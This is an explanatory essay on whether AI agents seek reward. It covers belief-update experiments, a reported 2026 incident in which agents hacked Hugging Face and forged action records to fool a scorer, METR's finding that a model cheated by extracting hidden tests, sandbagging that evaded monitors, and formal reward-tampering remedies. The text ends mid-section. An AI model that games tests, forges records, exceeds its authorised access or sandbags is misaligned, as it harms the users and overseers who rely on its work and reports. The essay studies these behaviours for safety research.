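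Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, therefore changed what models believe without putting anything in the prompt. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present some claim about the grader as true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, so a model can't just copy the behaviour. Marks and colleagues had used similar documents in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) to teach models which behaviours reward models score highly, and the models began to behave in those ways.

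Such a change in behaviour is ambiguous for the same reason as in Hubinger's test. A model that learns that graders like a certain style may adopt it to score well, or because it infers that users like it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls this inference *belief transfer*, and it ruined the team's early experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain way of writing loops. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

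Their solution was to teach the model two opposed preferences at once. In one copy of the model, the documents imply that the grader wants style f and the user wants the opposite. In a second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

rate of f when the grader wants f and the user doesn't − rate of f when the user wants f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. A model that aims to serve the user doesn't need to infer the user's preference from the grader's, because the documents describe both. The researchers used three neutral features of Python code, such as single or double quotation marks, and four "authorities": the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. Combining the six possible pairs of authorities with three features and two directions per feature gave 36 fine-tuned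 models per checkpoint tested.

Across four checkpoints of the o3 run, the gaps in favour of the grader generally grew as training went on. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, though we would expect them to grow too if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The gaps in favour of the grader clearly grew on average, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

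After the quotation mark tests, the researchers tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the work. The table gives the share of attempts, out of about 300, in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the work finished |
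|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second task, in which the model can falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The team picked one of the late checkpoint's attempts at the first task as an illustration. In it, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, then made the promise and broke it.

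The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed it. Most of the difference comes from the other belief, which made a model that usually broke its promises keep nearly all of them. A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain that. Nor can a simple desire to finish the work or to please the leadership, since either desire would have favoured breaking the promise in that condition. Of the three readings, a desire for the grader's approval fits best. A general habit of asking what the grader wants would also fit if it could take in new facts, but a habit that flexible differs little from a motive.

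### Checking the measure on known cases

To check that the measure didn't always point to the grader, the team tested it on models whose preferences they had chosen. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, to please the grader, the user and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. In the grader-pleasing model, for example, swapping the preferences of grader and user changed the rate of one style by 81 percentage points. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader from the start and the preference for pleasing the user was the weakest of the three they trained. That may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after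 seeing the result.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, both of which had learned to edit the test files in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model might have learned only a narrow trick, like always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about what earns reward. The documents about coding style did not mention the exploits, so a narrow trick should not have made the models more responsive to those documents.

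| Model | Average gap in favour of the grader before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for one feature on the short programming tasks. The increase in gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain as a narrow trick. The case is weaker for Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, and Redwood had the impression that it absorbed the training less strongly. The difference between the models also fits EleutherAI's finding that GPT-OSS models readily generalise cheating.

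*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* lists several reasons for caution. The rise over training comes from a single run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs about graders. Models sometimes failed to use what they had read, so a small gap might mean either that a model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't think of the documents. A future model might also recognise that someone had planted the belief.

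The method also does not distinguish a reward-seeker from a deceptively aligned agent, since both do what the grader favours while the grader has power over them. The same kind of document could in principle separate them. If it taught the model that graders still score its work but that the scores no longer lead to updates, only the reward-seeker would keep pursuing the score.

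## What frontier language models do when the task and the score differ

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers gave models new beliefs about their graders. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents formed a false belief about their grader on their own and acted on it for days. The episode left more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning, although nobody had designed it to reveal what they wanted.

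OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't be used to break into 30–40% of the targets.

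OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the benchmark's scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

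### Why the flag was not enough

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, an agent could have submitted this flag and received a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check where the flag came from. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that another model would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut.

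They therefore looked for ways to deceive a scorer that did not exist. They tried to swap the targets for easier ones, fake the record of their actions and interfere with the grading. They hoped Hugging Face would hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer made its decisions.

The agents already had the flag but thought they still lacked the scorer's approval. Wanting only the flag therefore doesn't explain why they would fake a record of breaking in by the specified route. Nor does wanting to break in by that route, since a fake record would not achieve it.

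This doesn't show that they preferred approval to doing the task. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so they gave up no real success by cheating. In the first hours, most of the messages were about finding valid solutions, but by 10 July most were about fooling the evaluation. An agent that cares about the task and cheats as a last resort would behave like this, but so would an agent that cares only about its score and tries the honest method first. The instructions also stated what would make the agents fail, so the agents didn't have to bring up the scoring themselves.

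### How the investigators judged the motive

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Most transcripts were too long to read in full, so the team had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. To study motives, these copies examined the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged each agent with every reason it gave for joining:

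| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags cannot show which reason mattered most, because at least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the two most common tags (97 had one and 89 had the other). The conclusion about motive depends more on a second classification, in which GPT-5.6 Sol picked a main reason for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer. They did not have time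 to check the classifications closely.

Another doubt is that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Wijk and colleagues found that the copies reading the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the team could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it let the team quote only thirty pieces of raw reasoning.

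Evidence that does not depend on these tags also supports the conclusion. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of what the agents did was part of large joint projects to fool or tamper with the evaluation. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent successfully faked the record of some actions, mostly in small and obvious tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they always said it was to deceive the automated scorer, never to deceive people.

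The agents showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One explanation that Wijk and colleagues consider is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at it. If so, training gave them a fairly detailed model of the reward process, including what it leaves out. But they could also have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge.

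### Agents that risked their own score

Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. For example, several set up scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. A faulty script could interrupt the grading, and the agent that wrote it would never see the report. One agent noted in its reasoning that setting up the script would be altruistic.

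An agent that wants only its own score should refuse such a risk unless it has nothing to lose. Many volunteers thought they were in that position, because their records already showed that they had seen the calculated flag. One of them still had a very large budget for further work, but reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the scripts deleted its own script minutes before submitting. It had estimated that its plan would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of spoiling its own result was perhaps more than 20%.

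These two agents weighed the risk as a reward-seeker would. Others gave help that could not raise their score, which is harder to explain if they cared only about their own reward. A reward-seeker that counts all copies of itself as one agent would help, and so would a model with a habit of cooperating. One researcher told the investigators that these agents had learned to work with other agents in some of their training. Since either explanation could be right, the agents' sacrifices are weak evidence that they care about reward beyond the current episode.

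The transcripts give more evidence about whether the agents thought they were doing what people wanted. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that decided it was intended. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged a similar limit but carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

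A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system to ask for access, because it regarded this as social engineering. So the agents had some concerns besides passing, but these concerns rarely changed their behaviour. Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking, but none did.

### One model, three measurements

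METR (2026) came across the same kind of behaviour when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

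METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
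|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails honestly in 4 and cheats successfully in 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if cheating attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 60% figure overstates the model's skill if the model tends to cheat where it would otherwise have failed. In METR's data, excluding cheating attempts also left no attempts for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as robust.

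The figures measure how much cheating affected the model's results, not why the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids, whatever the model's motive. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Wording could affect a model that wants a high score, since some instructions make the grader more noticeable, but it could also affect one that cheats out of habit or tries to guess what the user will tolerate.

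If GPT-5.6 Sol exploited similar loopholes in training without being caught, the updates would have reinforced cheating. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to examine its training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed investigating whether a model's misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the July agents because their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

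METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says that their review did not change its conclusions.)

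### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, with its next flagship model. It reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

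The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose that both models seriously misbehaved in 540 of 54,000 tasks, and that the monitor detected 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's. It would raise 432 flags for Sol and 216 for Astra, although they behaved equally badly. These detection rates are invented, and reduced visibility probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings, and found it significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. But a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and the card lists awareness of evaluations among the limits of its results.

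The card defines *verbalised metagaming* as written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. This becomes *oversight gaming* if the model acts on the reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to show. For example, a coding agent is metagaming if it writes "the tests probably include an empty list" and then handles empty lists properly. Leaving a customer's files alone only because it suspects a safety test would be oversight gaming.

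On its alignment research site, OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself and may be hard to classify as *terminal* (an end) or *instrumental* (a means). A model might think about its grader because it wants a high score or because the grader's preferences help it understand the task. So we cannot infer how many models are reward-seekers from how often models mention graders. OpenAI adds that models may stop putting such thoughts into words, so a drop in mentions could mean either that models metagame less or that they write less of it down.

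How far we can trust an agent's written reasoning depends partly on the setting. The July agents discussed forgery openly and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their thoughts, so they had little reason to disguise them. Their written plans are therefore fairly good evidence of what they were trying to do at the time, but weaker evidence of their final goals, because an agent can write "we need to pass" without saying why passing matters to it.

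Astra's reasoning deserves less trust, at least when the model has a reason to hide something. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model *sandbagged*, or deliberately underperformed, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But Transformer quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging. It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety work it doesn't like.

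If Williams is right, this counts against the idea that Astra simply wants a high score on whatever it is doing. A reward-seeker that cares about the current episode has no reason to do badly at it. A deceptively aligned agent might have one if a low score served its plans, and so might a model that disliked the work.

### Looking for unspoken thoughts

Researchers can also look inside the network for thoughts about graders. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's training. The system used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of evaluation, and used them to flag transcripts.

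An active feature can reveal something the model did not write down, but it doesn't show the model's goal. The same feature may activate whether the model identifies a loophole in order to avoid it or to use it.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and then repeating tests for misalignment, deception and flattery. If a model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested, some of its good behaviour depended on that awareness.

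Researchers could use the same method to study cheating, by weakening a model's representation of the grader and seeing whether the model still exploits faulty tests. If it stopped, its cheating would depend on that representation, as we would expect from a reward-seeker. If it continued, the cheating would more likely be a habit. Researchers would also have to check that the change hadn't just made the model worse at finding loopholes, for instance by asking it to find some.

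### Four explanations of the cheating

A model that cheats may want the score, may be trying to complete the task as literally stated, may think the user would approve, or may be acting on a habit that training rewarded. The evidence from July fits some of these explanations better than others.

The idea that models are guessing what the user wants is the weakest explanation of the attack on Hugging Face, because so many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. It may explain milder cases, such as when a user asks for passing tests and never looks at the code, which gives the model some reason to think that passing is enough. Models can also interpret instructions in their own favour, and find a reading in which the developers wanted the shortcut.

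The literal task does not explain the forgeries either, since the instructions required a real break-in through the specified weakness. Forgery is more plausible for an agent that treats "pass this test" as its whole task. Such an agent differs from a reward-seeker only if it would stop caring about scores when given a task that doesn't mention them.

Habit is harder to rule out. The agents invented new methods over several days and adapted them to a scorer they had only read about, which a narrow habit, such as copying expected answers into a program, cannot explain. A broad habit of persisting until something counts as a pass could explain it, particularly in a model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. If training rewarded the use of loopholes, the selection argument predicts either this kind of habit or a desire for the score, so it does not help us choose between them.

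The explanations make different predictions in situations that the July agents never faced:

| What drives the agent | A worse program would score higher, and nobody has mentioned scores | The agent is sure that nobody will score its work | An honest report that the task is impossible earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the score | Submits the worse program | Has no reason to cheat | Makes the report |
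| Completing the task as literally stated | Submits whichever program fits the instructions | Acts as it would with a grader | Keeps trying if the instructions demand it |
| Doing what it thinks the user wants | Submits the better program | Acts as it would with a grader | Makes the report if the user would want to know |
| A trained habit | Depends on what similar tasks rewarded | Cheats as before | May go on cheating |

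The column on unscored work does not identify every reward-seeker. Christiano expects an agent that picks whatever *would* score best if the episode were part of training. It would keep cheating when nobody is scoring, so it would look like an agent with a habit until its beliefs about the scoring rule changed. Researchers could test for this by telling the agent that graders now penalise the shortcut. A reward-seeker should stop using it immediately, while a habit should need new training to fade.

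All of these tests require the agent to believe what it is told about the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its evaluation environment when METR tested it, so it might well suspect that a statement such as "nobody will score this" was part of the test. Observing models in ordinary use could avoid some of this suspicion. If customers give a model impossible tasks and say they would rather be told a task is impossible than receive a fake solution, a model that fakes one anyway is giving up the honest answer they asked for. The July agents could not show this because they had no honest way to pass.

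## Ways to design reinforcement learning so that reward stays evidence

Testing a finished model may reveal its motive but cannot change it. Designers can try to build or train the agent so that its score remains evidence of working software and does not become the goal. How they do this depends on the agent. A planner searches for the actions with the highest expected value, and its programmers can define value in its code. A language model trained with policy gradients has no line of code that defines its goal, so its designers have to shape the goal through what training reinforces.

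### Judging plans by the present tests

Suppose the coding agent is a planner with ten problems to solve, and it can edit the tests. It considers two plans:

| Plan | Expected score under the tests in place at the time | Expected score under the present tests |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten honest programs, each with a 90% chance of passing | 9 | 9 |
| Replace the tests with "return True" and submit ten empty programs | 10 | 0 |

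An agent that predicts the scores it will receive edits the tests, because doing so scores 10 and writing the programs scores 9. An agent that grades its imagined future with its current tests writes the programs instead. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls the second design *current-reward-function optimisation* and suggests that Schmidhuber (2007) may have been the first to need it, for agents that could rewrite all their own code. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function in place at that time. An agent planning at time k would ordinarily maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, whereas the redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k).

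Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described a related agent that scores its whole history of actions and observations with a utility function it already has. The agent uses the resulting number to compare possible futures, so having that number in its memory doesn't make it a reward-maximiser. If its utility function values working software, it gives a low value to a future in which the number is overwritten but there is no working software.

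Designers often have good reasons to change the reward function, but the agent may have an incentive to avoid the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* illustrates this with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on special tiles that change how much reward it gets for rocks and diamonds.

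| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function, and plans as if its later self would keep using it | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

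The agent that ends up with diamonds has no reason to avoid the user because it makes a false assumption about its future. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to choose between an agent they can correct and one that protects its reward function.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if the reward function affects nothing but the agent's own choices. For instance, if people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

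An agent that leaves the tests alone can still fake what they measure. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. Hibbard (2012) proposed applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has covered its camera with pictures still knows that the diamonds aren't real. However, the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean "90% sure the program works" before the agent's world model is retrained and "90% sure it is broken" afterwards.

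All these designs assume that the programmers can decide what the agent uses to evaluate its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* calls any agent that optimises a reward signal an "RL agent", and it deals only with outer alignment. Programmers have no comparable control over a policy trained by gradient descent. They can protect the test file and update the policy with the original tests, but the network might still learn to pursue the logged 1.

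### Reward as a clue to a hidden goal

Judging plans by the current tests also preserves any mistakes in those tests. An agent that treats its instructions as evidence could notice such mistakes. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent treats the reward function as evidence of what the designers want. The designers wrote the function with certain training situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide in others.

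Suppose that no program in training had access to a customer's files. The designers would have written the same tests whether or not they minded programs deleting files, so the tests give the agent no information about this. If it started out 80% sure that they would mind, it still is. After release, it finds that deleting some files would make a program faster, which is worth 0.1. If the designers mind, the deletion costs 5. The expected value of deleting the files is

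0.1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.9

The agent therefore leaves them alone. An agent that took the tests literally would see only the gain of 0.1.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* uses people's behaviour as the evidence. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. This inference usually requires an assumption about how people choose, for example that the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value to the person.

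Suppose an agent sees a developer spend an hour fixing a bug that no test detects. If she wants working software, the fix is worth 2 more to her than moving on, so she makes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If she only wants the tests to pass, the fix is worth 1 less than moving on, so the probability is about 0.27. If the agent initially considered the two goals equally likely, it is now about 77% sure that she wants working software.

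Her behaviour is not always so informative. A developer who runs the tests every few minutes might value passing them for its own sake or might be using them to find bugs. The coding agent needs to know which, but common methods of learning from behaviour have trouble telling ends from means.

The formula linking behaviour to goals is a weak point too. The designers have to supply it, because the agent never observes the person's true reward function and so cannot check the formula against data. A formula for people's free choices also doesn't describe choices the agent has tampered with. If the agent typed the developer's commands for her, it might count those commands as evidence of her preferences.

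*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* shows that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that learns the intended reward function in this way has no reason to influence the user's data except to make it more informative. This is much better than wanting to forge the data, but it could still lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent might also ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

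### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that learns its goal while acting may be able to influence which goal it learns. Dewey described a *value learner*, which gives probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates them with experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it weights each possible future by the probabilities it would give those functions if that future came about. In the notation of reward functions, the value of a policy π is

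Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

The outer sum is over complete histories h and the inner sum is over reward functions R. A policy can score well by achieving a difficult goal or by leading to a history in which the agent has "learned" an easy one.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analysed an early version of this problem and designed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later defined two properties that would make the learning process safer:

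- A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. At every point, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience only helps it find out what those facts are. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)P(μ | h), where μ ranges over the possible environments.

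Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

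Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid where an agent can ask its parents which career to pursue. Collecting money earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary learner treats the first parent's answer as correct, and assigns each career a 50% chance of being right if it asks neither parent.

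They compared this agent with a *counterfactual* learner, which pursues the career it would have learned about if it had walked straight to its mother. This makes the process uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent actually does can change what its mother would have told it. The table gives their scores when the mother's answer counts as correct:

| What the agent knows about its parents | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
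|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 9.5: asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.9: goes straight to the money |
| Both will say doctor | −0.1: asks nobody and takes the money | 0.9: goes straight to the stethoscope |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45: asks the father, who is nearer | 5.0: asks the mother |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2: asks the father | 5.2: asks the father |

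When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking because an answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. It calculates its reward as 4.9 because it still gives banking a 50% chance. A coding agent could avoid a code review for the same reason.

The counterfactual learner has an advantage in this comparison because Armstrong and colleagues based its design on the answer they count as correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the ordinary learner goes wrong than of how to find the right goal.

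With the same method, a coding agent could aim to pass the tests its designers would have written if nobody had ever switched it on. It could still edit the test file, but the edited file would give it no evidence about those tests. The designers would have to define "the tests we would have written" precisely enough for a machine to use. They would also give up some control, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

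### Rewards that take an experiment to observe

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy removes the reward display. Her agent values something it cannot see directly but can estimate by running an experiment, which may take a lot of time or other resources. For the coding agent, the experiment might be to install a program for a customer and wait a week.

An agent cannot learn a hidden reward that differs between two states of the world if no experiment can tell those states apart. Kosoy therefore defines reward over *instrumental states*, which differ only if some sequence of actions could produce observable differences between them. The reward must also be linear in probability, so that an even chance of two states is worth the average of their values. She proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, there is an experiment whose estimate of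 the reward in its starting state is correct on average.

She also proves a limit on the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses by not knowing its environment from the start. The proof assumes the agent can never make an irreversible mistake, which she acknowledges is a problem for agents that can die.

An agent can still fake a reward that it cannot see. The value of a state is, in effect, the average result of running the experiment from that state, so if the experiment only reads the log, a state with a forged log has a high value. Editing the test file achieves nothing if the experiment first restores the original tests and then reruns them on a clean machine. Designers therefore have to choose an experiment that the agent cannot corrupt in advance.

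### Feedback from other situations

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) work out mathematically how much an agent can learn when it doesn't know which scores to trust. In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines what the agent sees instead. In one example, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

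Without further assumptions, the robot can't tell which rewards are true. For any world it might be in, there is a mirror world where a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the corruption differs so that every observation is the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. It might avoid the shower and bake cakes, but the reward for cakes could be the false one. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

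An agent that treats reward as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can still fail, even when the number of corrupt situations is limited. In one family of worlds with at most two corrupt situations, it does as badly in the worst case as an agent that simply maximises the reward it observes. If ten situations might be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 reward per step. The agent explores everything and settles on the situation that seems best, but another world fits the same observations and makes that situation the worst of all. This is a worst-case result, so an agent with good initial beliefs could do much better on average.

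The problem is hard because the agent learns about the reward in a situation only while it is there, so if the reward is inflated in that situation, the agent never sees evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. Suppose the coding agent sometimes works on a machine where it can edit the log. While it is there, the log may show 1 whatever the agent does. On a different machine, the agent could receive the designers' verdict on a session in which an agent edited the log, and that verdict would be 0.

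If at most q situations give false reports about reward, the agent can learn the true reward everywhere, provided that for each situation it can get a report either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q situations. If q is 2, five reports are enough, because at least three will be correct and outvote the others. The agent's average regret per step then falls towards zero. This result requires that the agent can always get from any situation to any other.

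It also requires that whether a report is false depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. That assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor but not for a mistake the designers make everywhere. If they never notice a certain bug, all five reports will be wrong in the same way. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, without such assumptions the agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one where every situation is corrupt in a consistent way.

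### Doubts about five approaches

This is close to the difficulty that led Cohen and colleagues to predict that advanced agents would interfere with their reward. Decoupled feedback helps because the designers supply an assumption about which reports to trust, which the agent could not learn from the reports alone. In their paper, Cohen and colleagues also discuss inverse reinforcement learning, quantilisation, risk aversion, imitation learning and myopia as ways to avoid the problem, along with their main concerns about each.

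Their general argument covers any agent that learns about its goal from observations, so it seems to apply to inverse reinforcement learning too. For example, an agent that learns from what a developer types could conclude that the keystrokes are the goal and produce them itself. If its programmers rule out this hypothesis from the start, the agent may be safe, but because of their assumption rather than what it learned.

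A *quantiliser* picks at random from the options that look good enough instead of taking the one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues found that this can make an agent more robust when high-reward options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose 1,000 possible programs would pass the tests, 5 of them by cheating. An agent that picks one at random cheats 0.5% of the time, whereas an agent that searches for the highest score might always find one of the 5. But if a faulty test makes honest success impossible, every passing program cheats, so picking at random doesn't help.

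Risk aversion, as in the worst-case planner that Cohen designed, should discourage the agent from experimenting with its reward, but it should also discourage useful experiments. Imitation learning gives the agent no reward to tamper with, and Cohen and Hutter defended its safety in their later paper. But an agent trained to copy people may not become much better than they are.

Cohen's warning about the agent that breaks the clock applies to myopia, or caring only about the near future. But myopia can also be a property of the training algorithm, and that form can be used with language models.

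### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. This can teach an agent to prepare a cheat in one step and benefit from it in the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, which gives each action credit only for its own reward:

- Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it raises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, the other terms are later rewards and γ is the discount factor.
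- MONA makes an action more likely if it raises r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that seem sensible to the overseer beforehand. The overseer must not base its approval on how things turned out.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a coding agent that writes its own tests. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem and writes ten tests, and another language model scores them for being valid and correct but not for how much they cover. It then writes a program and earns reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Invented numbers show where the temptation lies:

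| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial, all with the same answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

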